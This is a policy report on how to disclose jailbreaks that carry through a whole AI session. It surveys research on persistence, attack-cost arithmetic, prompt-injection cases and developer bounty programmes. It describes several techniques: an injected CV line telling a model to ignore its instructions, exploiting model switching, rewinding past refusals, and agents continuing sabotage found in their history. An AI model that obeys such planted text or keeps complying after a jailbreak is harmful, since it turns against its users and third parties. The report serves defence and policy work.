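# Disclosure duties when one jailbreak can take over a whole AI session

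## Background: jailbreaks, sessions and vulnerability disclosure

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that makes it do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anyone who finds one knows of a weakness in a product that other people rely on, and has to decide whom to tell. The software industry developed a routine for this decades ago, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, and the vendor gets time to fix it before it becomes public. It is still unclear how well this routine suits jailbreaks. It is especially hard to apply when one jailbreak keeps working for the rest of a conversation, because the harm may come from requests made long after the attack, or may affect someone who never saw the attack.

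### Sessions

A session is one continuous exchange with an AI system, including the earlier messages, files and tool results that the model reads at each step. A language model does not follow a conversation by remembering it, as a person would. Each time it has to produce a reply, the software around it passes it the exchange so far as one long text. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, put this in symbols. Let M be the model, q a prohibited question, and f(q) the same question after an attacker has reworded it or attached extra text. The first answer is

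o₁ = M(f(q))

and the answer to a second question, q₂, is

o₂ = M([f(q); o₁; q₂])

where the semicolons join the texts end to end. When the second question arrives, the attack text and the model's own compliant answer are still part of what the model reads. A new session normally starts without them.

A session can also contain a lot of text the user never saw. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task by calling other software, the web pages and files it reads go into the same running text.

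### Refusals and safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company trains its Claude models to refuse questions about making biological or chemical weapons. The extremes are easy to specify, since Anthropic wants Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The boundary is harder to draw in cybersecurity, where a program's owner and a thief may send identical requests to search the program for weaknesses. Anthropic therefore blocks many security requests that are probably harmless so that it catches more of the dangerous ones.

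"Safeguards" here means all the layers of protection a developer uses, of which refusal training is only one. Developers also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. They limit who can use some models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 but kept Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Finally, developers monitor use by searching past records for patterns of misuse.

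Each layer lets some jailbreaks through. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. A jailbreak can also beat one layer and fail at the next, so people can disagree about whether it succeeded. When a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A rule requiring developers to disclose jailbreaks would first need a way to settle such disputes.

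### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and session capture

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields. Its example is "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT prompt that users could attach to almost any question, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few requests.

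In June 2026, Amazon researchers used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same and classed the jailbreak as minor, one grade below a narrow harmful jailbreak. By then the US government had imposed export controls, and Anthropic had suspended the model for all users, keeping it offline for nearly three weeks.

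Universal jailbreaks are harder to find than they were, but testers still find them. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, needed six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a later one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant. If so, anyone writing disclosure rules has to assume that people will keep finding jailbreaks.

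Universality describes a jailbreak's range, not how long its effect lasts. An attacker may have to paste the same text in front of every request. In this report, session capture means that after one successful jailbreak, a model keeps complying with prohibited requests for the rest of the session without a fresh attack. The term is descriptive and no law uses it, so deciding whether a law covers session capture requires interpreting the law's own wording.

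The closest research is by Yang and colleagues, who observed that earlier automated attacks targeted one question at a time and had to start again for the next. They asked what happens if an attacker who has succeeded once keeps asking, either for more detail on the same subject or about a different harmful subject. They worried that a model jailbroken in the first exchange might answer any later question. In their tests on older models, the effect carried over only some of the time, so capture is better treated as a matter of degree. Persistence means how long capture lasts and for what share of later requests.

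Session capture concerns the exchanges after a jailbreak succeeds. It is easy to confuse with attacks that need several exchanges to succeed, such as Crescendo, a technique that Microsoft described in 2024. In Crescendo, the user opens with harmless questions and moves gradually toward a prohibited one, sometimes reaching it in fewer than ten exchanges, according to Kumari, in *Explained*.

Some evidence suggests that making a jailbreak last takes separate work from making it succeed. CNAS reports that the UK institute built a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single-turn conversations within hours, but took days to extend it to longer work by agents.

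### Whose session, and who needs the warning

A user may take over their own session with a jailbreak to get help that the model would otherwise refuse. In this misuse case, the user is the attacker and needs no warning. Those at risk are outside the session, such as a company whose network the user then attacks, and usually nobody can identify them beforehand. A warning is most useful to the developer, other developers whose models share the weakness, and public authorities, because they can fix the weakness or prepare for its use. Ordinary users could do little with a warning, and a detailed one would give the method to more attackers.

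The injection case is different because the user is the victim. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to redirect the model against its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to social engineering, which tricks people into acting against their own interests, and stresses that the culprit is a third party, neither the user nor the AI. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate, who needs no access to the recruiter's system, hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

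That hidden line sways one decision, and a model would not ordinarily refuse to approve a CV. So a prompt injection need not involve a jailbreak or capture the session. It becomes session capture when the planted text also gets the model past its safeguards and the effect outlasts the step at which the model read it. A model that read a poisoned document in the morning might still be following an outsider's instructions in the afternoon, with access to the user's files and email. In that case, both the user and the deployer, the business that built the model into its product or operations, have a strong claim to a warning. Both may need to check what the model did while it was following those instructions.

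David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Database software can keep instructions and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and nothing inside it marks which passages are commands and which are content. At worst, an attacker can do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools. For someone affected by an injection, news of a fix may therefore be less useful than an account of what the model could access.

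### How a software flaw becomes public

Suppose a clinic's booking software lets anyone who changes a number in the web address open another patient's appointments. A security researcher notices the bug and reports it privately to the company that makes the software. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* calls the researcher the finder, the company the vendor, and the clinics that run the software deployers. If the vendor does not answer, or if the same faulty component is in a dozen companies' products, a coordinator can step in to pass on information and help the parties agree on a common timetable. CERT/CC, part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this work since 1988.

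The vendor checks that the bug is real and decides how urgent it is. The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a flaw a numerical severity score. The bug also gets an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that the MITRE Corporation manages, so that people discussing it know they mean the same bug.

The parties keep quiet about a bug while the vendor writes a patch, because a public warning without a remedy helps attackers more than defenders. This period is called the embargo, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it traditionally lasts a few months. But CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely as the embargo lengthens and more parties join it, and that someone else may find the same bug independently. Evidence that attackers are already using the bug is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

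When the patch is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory, a notice giving the affected versions, the bug's severity and what to do about it. The researcher and the coordinator may publish their own. Patients' appointments remain exposed until the clinics install the patch.

Several of these steps do not fit AI models well. Most people use a model as an online service, so the developer can change it centrally and customers have nothing to install. CERT/CC notes that operators often fix flaws in cloud services without any public disclosure. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, add that users cannot see which version of a hosted model they are using, and that outsiders cannot reproduce a problem once the developer has dealt with it. An unannounced fix protects future sessions but leaves a user in the injection case uninformed about last week's session.

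A jailbreak fix may also be less complete than a software patch. A patch for the booking software would close the hole. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which is very good but not a guarantee. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a weakness in one AI system is often present in similar ones. A finder who tells only one developer may leave several others exposed, and an advisory about one model may hint at weaknesses in the others.

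### Reporting a weakness and reporting an event

A vulnerability is a weakness, whether or not anyone has used it, while an incident is something that has happened. The booking bug was a vulnerability from the day the vendor shipped it, and it led to an incident when a stranger first opened a patient's record. Much of the legal argument over jailbreaks depends on this distinction, because a duty to report incidents may not apply to a weakness that its finder reported privately and nobody abused.

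The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) bases its scheme on the distinction between sharing information about vulnerabilities and reporting incidents. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists jailbreaks among the vulnerabilities that members share with one another under a voluntary agreement signed in March 2025. It describes incident reporting as one-way, from a company to an authority, and required only when an event meets defined criteria. Near misses and early warning signs are to be shared voluntarily. The Forum argues that companies would share less if sharing a flaw could itself trigger a legal duty to report.

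That fear is reasonable, and it comes from the companies that would carry the duty. The voluntary channel also has a narrow membership, so a method of taking over sessions could circulate among six developers without any deployer or user hearing of it. Other industries have also had to decide which reports to require and which to leave voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine incident-reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It treats how to handle near misses, and how to balance mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels, as choices for the system's designers.

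Jailbreaks can easily produce cases near the line between a vulnerability and an incident. Suppose a researcher takes over a session on a live public service, obtains a series of prohibited answers, deletes them and reports the method. Nobody is harmed, and under the Forum's approach this looks like a vulnerability to share. But CERT/CC defines an incident as a violation, or attempted violation, of a security policy, and the researcher may have violated one several times. Whether the case legally counts as an incident depends on the definition in the particular law.

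CERT/CC describes coordinated disclosure as a process in which participants keep asking who else needs to know what, and when, until the answer is nobody. The same question applies to session capture, in which one successful jailbreak takes over a whole session.

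## How one jailbreak can carry through a whole session

Who needs to hear about a session capture depends partly on how long it lasts and how much it lets through, both of which vary a great deal between models. Researchers can explain fairly well why an earlier jailbreak affects later answers, but the most direct measurements come from models several generations old.

### Why one answer affects the next

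Suppose an attacker uses a jailbreak to get a model to answer one prohibited question, then asks a second one without a jailbreak. The model would probably have refused the second question if it had arrived alone. But the model processes the whole session before it replies, and the session now includes an example of the assistant answering a prohibited question without objecting. That example is evidence of how this assistant replies, so it makes compliance more likely. If the model does comply, a third question will follow two examples of compliance.

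Some of the effect may come from the attack text rather than the model's own answers, since the text is still in the session and may be working a second time. But examples of compliance also seem to matter. Earlier research found that putting a long series of harmful questions and answers before a new harmful question can make a model much more likely to answer it. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) mixed harmful examples with harmless ones and found that the two are not interchangeable. So a model does not appear to learn a general habit of complying, and an afternoon of help with spreadsheets should not have the same effect as one prohibited answer.

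*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) tested the effect of conversation history more directly by keeping the final question fixed and changing what came before it. Models complied less often when the researchers shortened the history or inserted a refusal.

Even text unrelated to safety can change how a model responds to an attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on seven older open models. They varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model, using descriptions of ordinary personality traits. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Without an attack, the models refused every harmful request whatever the system prompt. A pattern in the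 models' internal activity associated with refusing strongly predicted which attacks would succeed. The study did not vary the earlier conversation, so it is only indirect evidence about capture, but it suggests that earlier text can move a model closer to refusing or further from it before the harmful question arrives.

Rereading the conversation can also help a model resist misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test in which a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, as separate technical questions. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had put together. In tests on violent extremism, it also rejected attempts to "start fresh" partway through. If a model judged each message alone, a jailbreak would be less likely to carry through the session, but users could more easily get harmful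 help by splitting a request into parts.

### Tools, changes of model and stored memory

An agent's history includes its actions as well as its words, so the record of any harmful command it has run is in its context when it chooses the next one. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 frontier models from six providers a log of earlier tool calls, some of them harmful, and had each model pick the next action in 100 scenarios. Under neutral instructions, the strongest aligned models chose the unsafe action less than 4% of the time. With an added instruction to stay consistent with the earlier steps, the rate rose to 91–98%.

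After a history of safe actions, the same request for consistency produced unsafe choices less than 7% of the time, so the request alone did not cause the effect. One harmful step was enough for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while GPT-5.5 needed three. Within each aligned family, the flagship model was the most affected. These results are reassuring about history alone, but its combination with instructions is worrying because a deployer could easily ask an agent to be consistent for good reasons. However, the experiment supplied the harmful steps ready-made, so it does not measure how often a real jailbreak would produce them.

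The log in such a test can come from a different model than the one that reads it. This can also happen in a chat service that lets users change models during a conversation, because the new model receives the old model's answers as part of its own history. An attacker could jailbreak a weaker model and then switch to a stronger one, which would receive a history of complying with requests it might have refused. It is unclear how well this works on current models. If it does work, the weakest model's safeguards affect the security of every other model in the service.

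Developers can also switch models as a safeguard. On most interfaces, when classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the attacker loses access to the more capable model.

Session capture, as defined here, ends with the session, but stored memory could carry some of the effect into later ones. Some assistants save notes about a user and load them into later conversations, and agents save files that they may read again. If a captured model writes part of the attacker's text into a note or file, the next session may begin with that text. This seems most serious in the injection case, where a user who opens a new conversation would reasonably expect a clean start. Whether a saved note is enough to restore the capture depends on what the product stores and how it presents the note to the model.

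### What the Many-Turn Jailbreaking study found

In 2025, Yang and colleagues published the most direct test of capture. They built a benchmark, MTJ-Bench, from 320 harmful questions in an existing test set and ran it on 14 open models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They used four automated attack methods on each first question, then asked follow-up questions without any new attack.

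The researchers used two kinds of follow-up. For each first question, they drew ten unrelated harmful questions and asked them regardless of whether the first attack had worked. They also wrote eleven general requests to expand on the first answer, which they used only when the first attack had succeeded. Averaged across the models, the unrelated follow-ups succeeded 20% to 29% of the time, depending on the attack method, and the related ones succeeded 53% to 65% of the time.

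The related figure describes what happens after a successful jailbreak, but the unrelated figure also includes conversations in which the first attack failed. The unrelated figure therefore probably understates how often a captured model answers an unrelated question, and the two figures do not show that such a model is two or three times as willing to stay on the subject as to change it.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Each range below runs from the least to the most successful of the four attack methods.

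| Model | Unrelated follow-ups answered | Related follow-ups answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 2–4% | 14–25% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3–11% | 10–18% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8–11% | 25–40% |
| Vicuna 13B | 14–40% | 64–87% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 38–62% | 59–93% |
| Zephyr 7B | 65–72% | 71–87% |
| Average of all 15 models | 20–29% | 53–65% |

Some follow-ups therefore still failed after a successful first attack, even on models with weak safety training. On Claude 3 Sonnet, most did. Some of these figures rest on very little data. One attack method succeeded on only about one in 320 first questions to Claude 3 Sonnet, which leaves roughly eleven related follow-ups to count.

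The scoring probably overstates how harmful the related answers were. Another model judged whether each one was harmful, and it agreed fairly well with the researchers on 100 examples. But a quarter of the first questions asked for copyrighted text, and for those the judge had instructions to count any answer as a violation, even though extra detail about a song lyric is much less harmful than extra detail about a weapon.

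A smaller test ran two Llama 2 models through five turns. They answered only 3% to 4% of the unrelated second questions, but the reported success rates for turns three to five were between 67% and 80%. The researchers explain that a model that had answered the second question was very likely to continue, so the later figures seem to count only conversations in which it had done so. If so, the second question was the main obstacle, and a model that had answered twice was much more likely to answer the next question than one that had answered once.

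On average, the attacker also got answers to 9% to 12% of the test questions by asking them as follow-ups after they had failed as first questions. This share almost doubled on two models when the researchers raised the number of follow-ups from 10 to 200.

### A measure of persistence

A high success rate on later requests does not by itself show that capture has occurred. Zephyr answered about two-thirds of the unrelated follow-ups, but it may have been willing to answer many of them anyway. A useful measure has to subtract what the model would have done without the earlier jailbreak:

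persistence = s − b

Persistence is s − b, where s is the share of later prohibited requests that the model answers after one successful jailbreak, with no new attack, and b, the baseline, is the share of the same requests that it answers in a comparable session with no earlier successful jailbreak. If a model answers 50% of later requests after a jailbreak and 2% without one, its persistence is 48 percentage points. A tester should report s for each later turn as well as overall, because an effect that lasts for three exchanges is a different problem from one that lasts for three hundred.

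Yang and colleagues do not report this difference, but their averages allow a rough estimate for unrelated follow-ups. GCG, one of the four attack methods, succeeded on 46% of first questions, and the models answered 21% of all the unrelated follow-ups. The study also reports a 9% rate for follow-ups that succeeded after the first attack had failed, but its wording allows two readings. If it means 9% of all follow-ups, the models answered about 26% after a success and 17% after a failure, so persistence was about 9 points. If it means 9% of the follow-ups that came after a failure, the two rates were about 35% and 9%, so persistence was about 26 points. Both estimates pool very different models. A weakly trained model tends to answer both the first question and the follow-up, which makes the two successes look more closely connected than they may be within any one model.

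Persistence matters to an attacker because it saves work. As an illustration, suppose an attacker wants answers to 20 prohibited questions, and each fresh attack succeeds 1 time in 20. Without capture, each answer takes 20 attempts on average, so 20 answers take about 400. With capture, the attacker needs about 20 attempts for the first answer. If plain follow-ups then succeed half the time, the other 19 answers take two attempts each, or 38 in all. The total is about 58. In general, for n answers,

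attempts ≈ 1/a + (n − 1)/s

where a is the success rate of a fresh attack.

The example assumes that success rates stay constant, that each attempt is independent of the last, that the attacker can ask again after a refusal, and that nobody closes the account. The third assumption matters most. If a refusal ended the capture and the attacker had to break in again each time, the total would be about 229, which is still lower than without capture, but most of the advantage would be gone. Capture also helps more when fresh attacks are difficult, so attackers benefit most from it against the best-defended models. An attacker whose method already works on three requests in four needs only about 27 attempts for 20 answers, and gains little from capture.

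Capture also reduces the attacker's failures from about 380 to about 38. A developer watching for repeated refusals from one account would have a tenth as many chances to notice.

A refusal matters more in a long agent task than in a list of separate questions, because it can stop the whole task. If a task has 50 steps and the model complies with each one 95% of the time, it completes all 50 only about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 60%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about cyberattacks, where serious help takes dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if each turn needed its own jailbreak, the model's performance would suffer and the attacker's costs would rise exponentially. OpenAI therefore worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task.

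### Evidence from current models

No 2026 result shows persistence in the sense defined above, but several come close, most importantly those from the UK AI Security Institute. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the institute had broken every system it tested, although the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. In April 2026 the institute needed six hours to break GPT-5.5, which is near the top of that range.

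The institute's interim findings on Fable 5 appear in Anthropic's system card, published in June 2026 shortly before the company suspended the model. The testers had spent days adapting jailbreaks for use on agents. These jailbreaks sometimes carried the model through several malicious tool calls, but not reliably through a complete long task. This looks like partial capture, and it fits the arithmetic above, in which a high success rate per step still leaves most long tasks unfinished. The institute was still improving the attack when the model launched. It also cautioned that the testing window was short and the setting new, so the time spent on the attack is not a fair measure of how Fable 5 compares with other models.

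The results for GPT-5.6, published in July, were worse for the defence. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, and some lasted through long agent tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Testers often needed only hours to find one, and the jailbroken model seemed as capable as before. The testers had help that ordinary attackers wouldn't have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live feedback from its classifiers. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

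It is difficult to say how much of this was session capture, because the published summary does not separate two possible explanations. A jailbreak may last through a long task because one early success changed what followed, or because the attacker's software repeated the attack at every step. The difference hardly matters to a company under attack, but it matters to an injection victim, whose attacker may get only one chance to place text in the session.

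The institute has also tested whether models continue misconduct already in their history. It placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, in the middle of research tasks where an AI agent had already begun sabotaging the work. Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases, the same as GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 continued such tasks more often than earlier Claude models, though Anthropic did not consider the result actively dangerous because the testers had written the earlier steps. Neither case involved a jailbreak, but Sol's low rate is some evidence that a history of misconduct is not enough to take over a strong model.

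Models can become less likely to refuse harmful requests over a long conversation, even without an initial jailbreak. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a simulated user who kept pressing for harmful help. Every model tested gave fewer safe answers by the eleventh turn than at the first. The decline continued in longer conversations even though a growing share of the user's messages were harmless, which suggests that the accumulated history contributed. The study does not establish that history was the only cause. Its simulated user also differs from one who jailbreaks the model once and then makes plain requests.

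Many other jailbreak tests are not set up to measure persistence. The conversations in *ADVERSA* (2026), for example, end as soon as a jailbreak succeeds, which is where a test of capture would need to begin. Franco (2026) ran a much larger automated campaign against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, covering 7,826 harmful requests, and concluded that both remain reliably breakable under sustained pressure. That finding concerns how often attacks succeed and does not show how the models behave afterward.

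The same limit applies to the best public comparison between developers. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cybersecurity. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

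This is consistent with the UK institute's success against GPT-5.6. FAR.AI's estimates assume a low-effort attacker using its own toolkit, while the institute used experts with special access. FAR.AI also warns that surviving its tests does not make a model secure. For session capture, the comparison is mainly useful for showing where persistence would matter. An attacker with a cheap universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 can just reuse it, whereas someone who has finally broken into Fable 5 has a strong reason to want the effect to last.

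### Ways to interrupt capture

The most developed defence uses separate systems to check the conversation as it goes on. With Fable 5, a small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. In every GPT-5.6 conversation, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to scan messages for sensitive topics, then sends the relevant ones to a slower model that judges the reply. On two of the three GPT-5.6 models, another system can pause an answer during a check. An attacker who has jailbroken the main model still has to get past these systems on each later turn.

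In one of OpenAI's own tests, nearly all the protection came from the separate safeguards. The company searched automatically for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on a set of tasks that involve reproducing software vulnerabilities, often over hundreds of tool calls. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83% of the tasks, almost exactly the same share as without a jailbreak. With blocking on, it completed 10%, and after further fixes it completed none using that particular attack.

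Safeguards that screen every turn can still take many turns to detect an attack. On a benchmark that asks models to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Anthropic's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The first turns of such a task may look like ordinary debugging. One outside testing firm found that the classifiers detected a broader pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. This is a reason to screen the accumulated conversation as well as the latest message.

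A screen that misses a universal jailbreak once may well miss it again, because a universal jailbreak is a method that gets past the safeguards repeatedly. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's system caught about 81% of high-risk cybersecurity material. Five misses in a row would be extremely rare if each miss were independent, but misses of the same jailbreak may well not be.

Developers can also protect the conversation history. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* explained in 2025 that most providers relied on the customer's software to send the full history with each request, so the customer could alter it. Microsoft recommended keeping the history on the provider's servers, as ChatGPT and its own Copilot already did, or adding a cryptographic signature so that the provider could detect changes. Either step stops an attacker from inventing earlier compliance,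 but neither helps if the model really did give a prohibited answer, because the history is then genuine.

A refusal that stays in the conversation makes later compliance less likely, but an attacker who controls the history can delete the refusal and go back a step, losing very little. Anthropic's automated attacker could run for up to 400 turns and rewind or restart whenever it was blocked. It completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. Human participants in the company's bug bounty could not rewind, which Anthropic lists as one reason to be cautious about their low success rate.

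The simplest way to interrupt a jailbreak is to start a new session. A service could do this automatically after detecting the jailbreak, or it could remove the affected part of the conversation and continue from an earlier point. In the misuse case, a reset forces the attacker to jailbreak the model again, which is a serious obstacle only if jailbreaking is hard. In the injection case, a reset should end the attacker's control unless the model rereads the planted text from a memory, file or web page, so any advice to users to start a new chat would have to cover those sources too. A reset also cannot undo an email the agent has already sent.

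All these measures depend on the developer or deployer controlling the service. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately can edit the conversation history freely and leave out the classifiers. Microsoft notes that this makes the problem hard to fix completely for open models.

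## How a jailbreak gets reported to its developer

A developer can only disclose a jailbreak it knows about. It may find some through its own monitoring or hired testers, but outsiders with no obligation to the developer find others. Whether these outsiders report a jailbreak depends on where they can send the report, what they must promise in return and what legal risk they run.

### The software routine

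Two voluntary international standards describe how software companies should handle a report of a security flaw. ISO/IEC 29147 covers a company's dealings with outsiders, from receiving the report to publishing an advisory. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, which includes checking whether the flaw is real, developing a remedy and releasing it.

Software embargoes have customary lengths. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it receives a report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish details after 30 days for more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch. A deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry and assures the finder that the embargo will end.

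ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on baseline security for AI systems, calls on developers and operators to publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy. The requirement leaves open whether the policy must cover jailbreaks, and developers disagree about whether it should.

### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for jailbreak reports in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both companies pay for some jailbreaks, but only through private programmes whose members sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

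In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for jailbreaks involving biological risks into an ongoing programme. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses whom to admit. In the earlier round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), participants had to find one prompt that would get answers to five biosafety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. It is unclear from the published summary whether all five answers could come from the same chat. If they could, a prompt that took over the session might have won. If each question needed its own chat, the challenge tested only whether the prompt was universal.

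Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also focuses on universal jailbreaks that produce detailed answers to biological questions. It runs on HackerOne, a platform for bounty programmes, and gives participants free access to a model with the current classifiers attached. Anthropic grades submissions against an internal rubric at its sole discretion.

The companies' public programmes mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), does accept prompt injections that reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the user's data. A finder could therefore report session capture there in the injection case, but probably not in the misuse case.

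Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code, but asks people who find jailbreaks to report them by email. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) contains a similar invitation with a different email address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the private programmes has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That seems too strong for Anthropic, since it invites such emails. But Anthropic promises to acknowledge ordinary security reports within three business days, and it is unclear whether this covers emailed jailbreaks.

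Anthropic has a more open route for reporting cyber jailbreaks. It launched a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the US government intervened over that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers.

| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | NDA | Top reward |
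|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal, biological | Yes | $50,000 |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal, biological | Yes | $35,000 |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber, Fable 5 only | No | None |
| Email to Anthropic | Any | None stated | None stated |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. The timing supports their view. A more charitable explanation is that security researchers already have established practices for publishing flaws, while a method for getting weapons advice can't be withdrawn once it is published. But this would justify keeping the method secret more easily than keeping its existence secret.

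For comparison, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for flaws in its ordinary software. The sums are not directly comparable, since the top software reward is for exceptional critical findings, but a skilled finder choosing how to spend a month would notice the difference. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, some finders may sell jailbreaks on the black market.

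### Why other developers exclude jailbreaks

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google has given the fullest explanation. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports two of Google's reasons: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Google has also argued that fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. For jailbreaks, it relies on the reporting tools inside its products.

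The first reason does not account for victims outside the session in the misuse case, and it fails altogether in the injection case, where the session belongs to the victim. Google seems to recognise this distinction. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google's AI bounty covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends content violations elsewhere.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the claim that fixes take a long time. They argue that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within weeks of the Amazon report, which supports their view. Google's point about completeness is stronger, but it is mainly an argument against promising a full repair. A developer that cannot prevent every jailbreak still has good reason to want reports of the ones people find.

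The two critics also tried Google's in-product tools. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints comes with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither tool has a place to explain the method used to get a response. This would be especially a problem for session capture, because a reviewer can learn little from a single bad answer about what the model did over the next twenty requests.

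OpenAI has argued, much as Google has, that model security issues are poorly suited to bounties because it cannot fix them directly as standalone flaws. Piao and colleagues worry that AI companies appear to be shipping products they admit they can never fully fix.

### How common the gaps are

Piao and colleagues looked beyond the largest developers, taking 264 AI vendors from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They found 168 disclosure policies. They classed 44% of the vendors as silent, meaning they accept vulnerability reports but their policies do not address AI. Another 39% were restrictive, and only 16% clarified how to report AI flaws.

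The term "restrictive" overstates how many vendors deliberately refuse reports. Of the 103 vendors in that group, only seven explicitly turned away AI reports, and the other 96 had no reporting channel of any kind. The 115 vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still accept reports about it. One of them, the coding tool Cursor, has patched a serious prompt-injection flaw, and 49 use bounty platforms whose forms include AI flaws. In both cases, a finder cannot know beforehand whether the company will take the report seriously.

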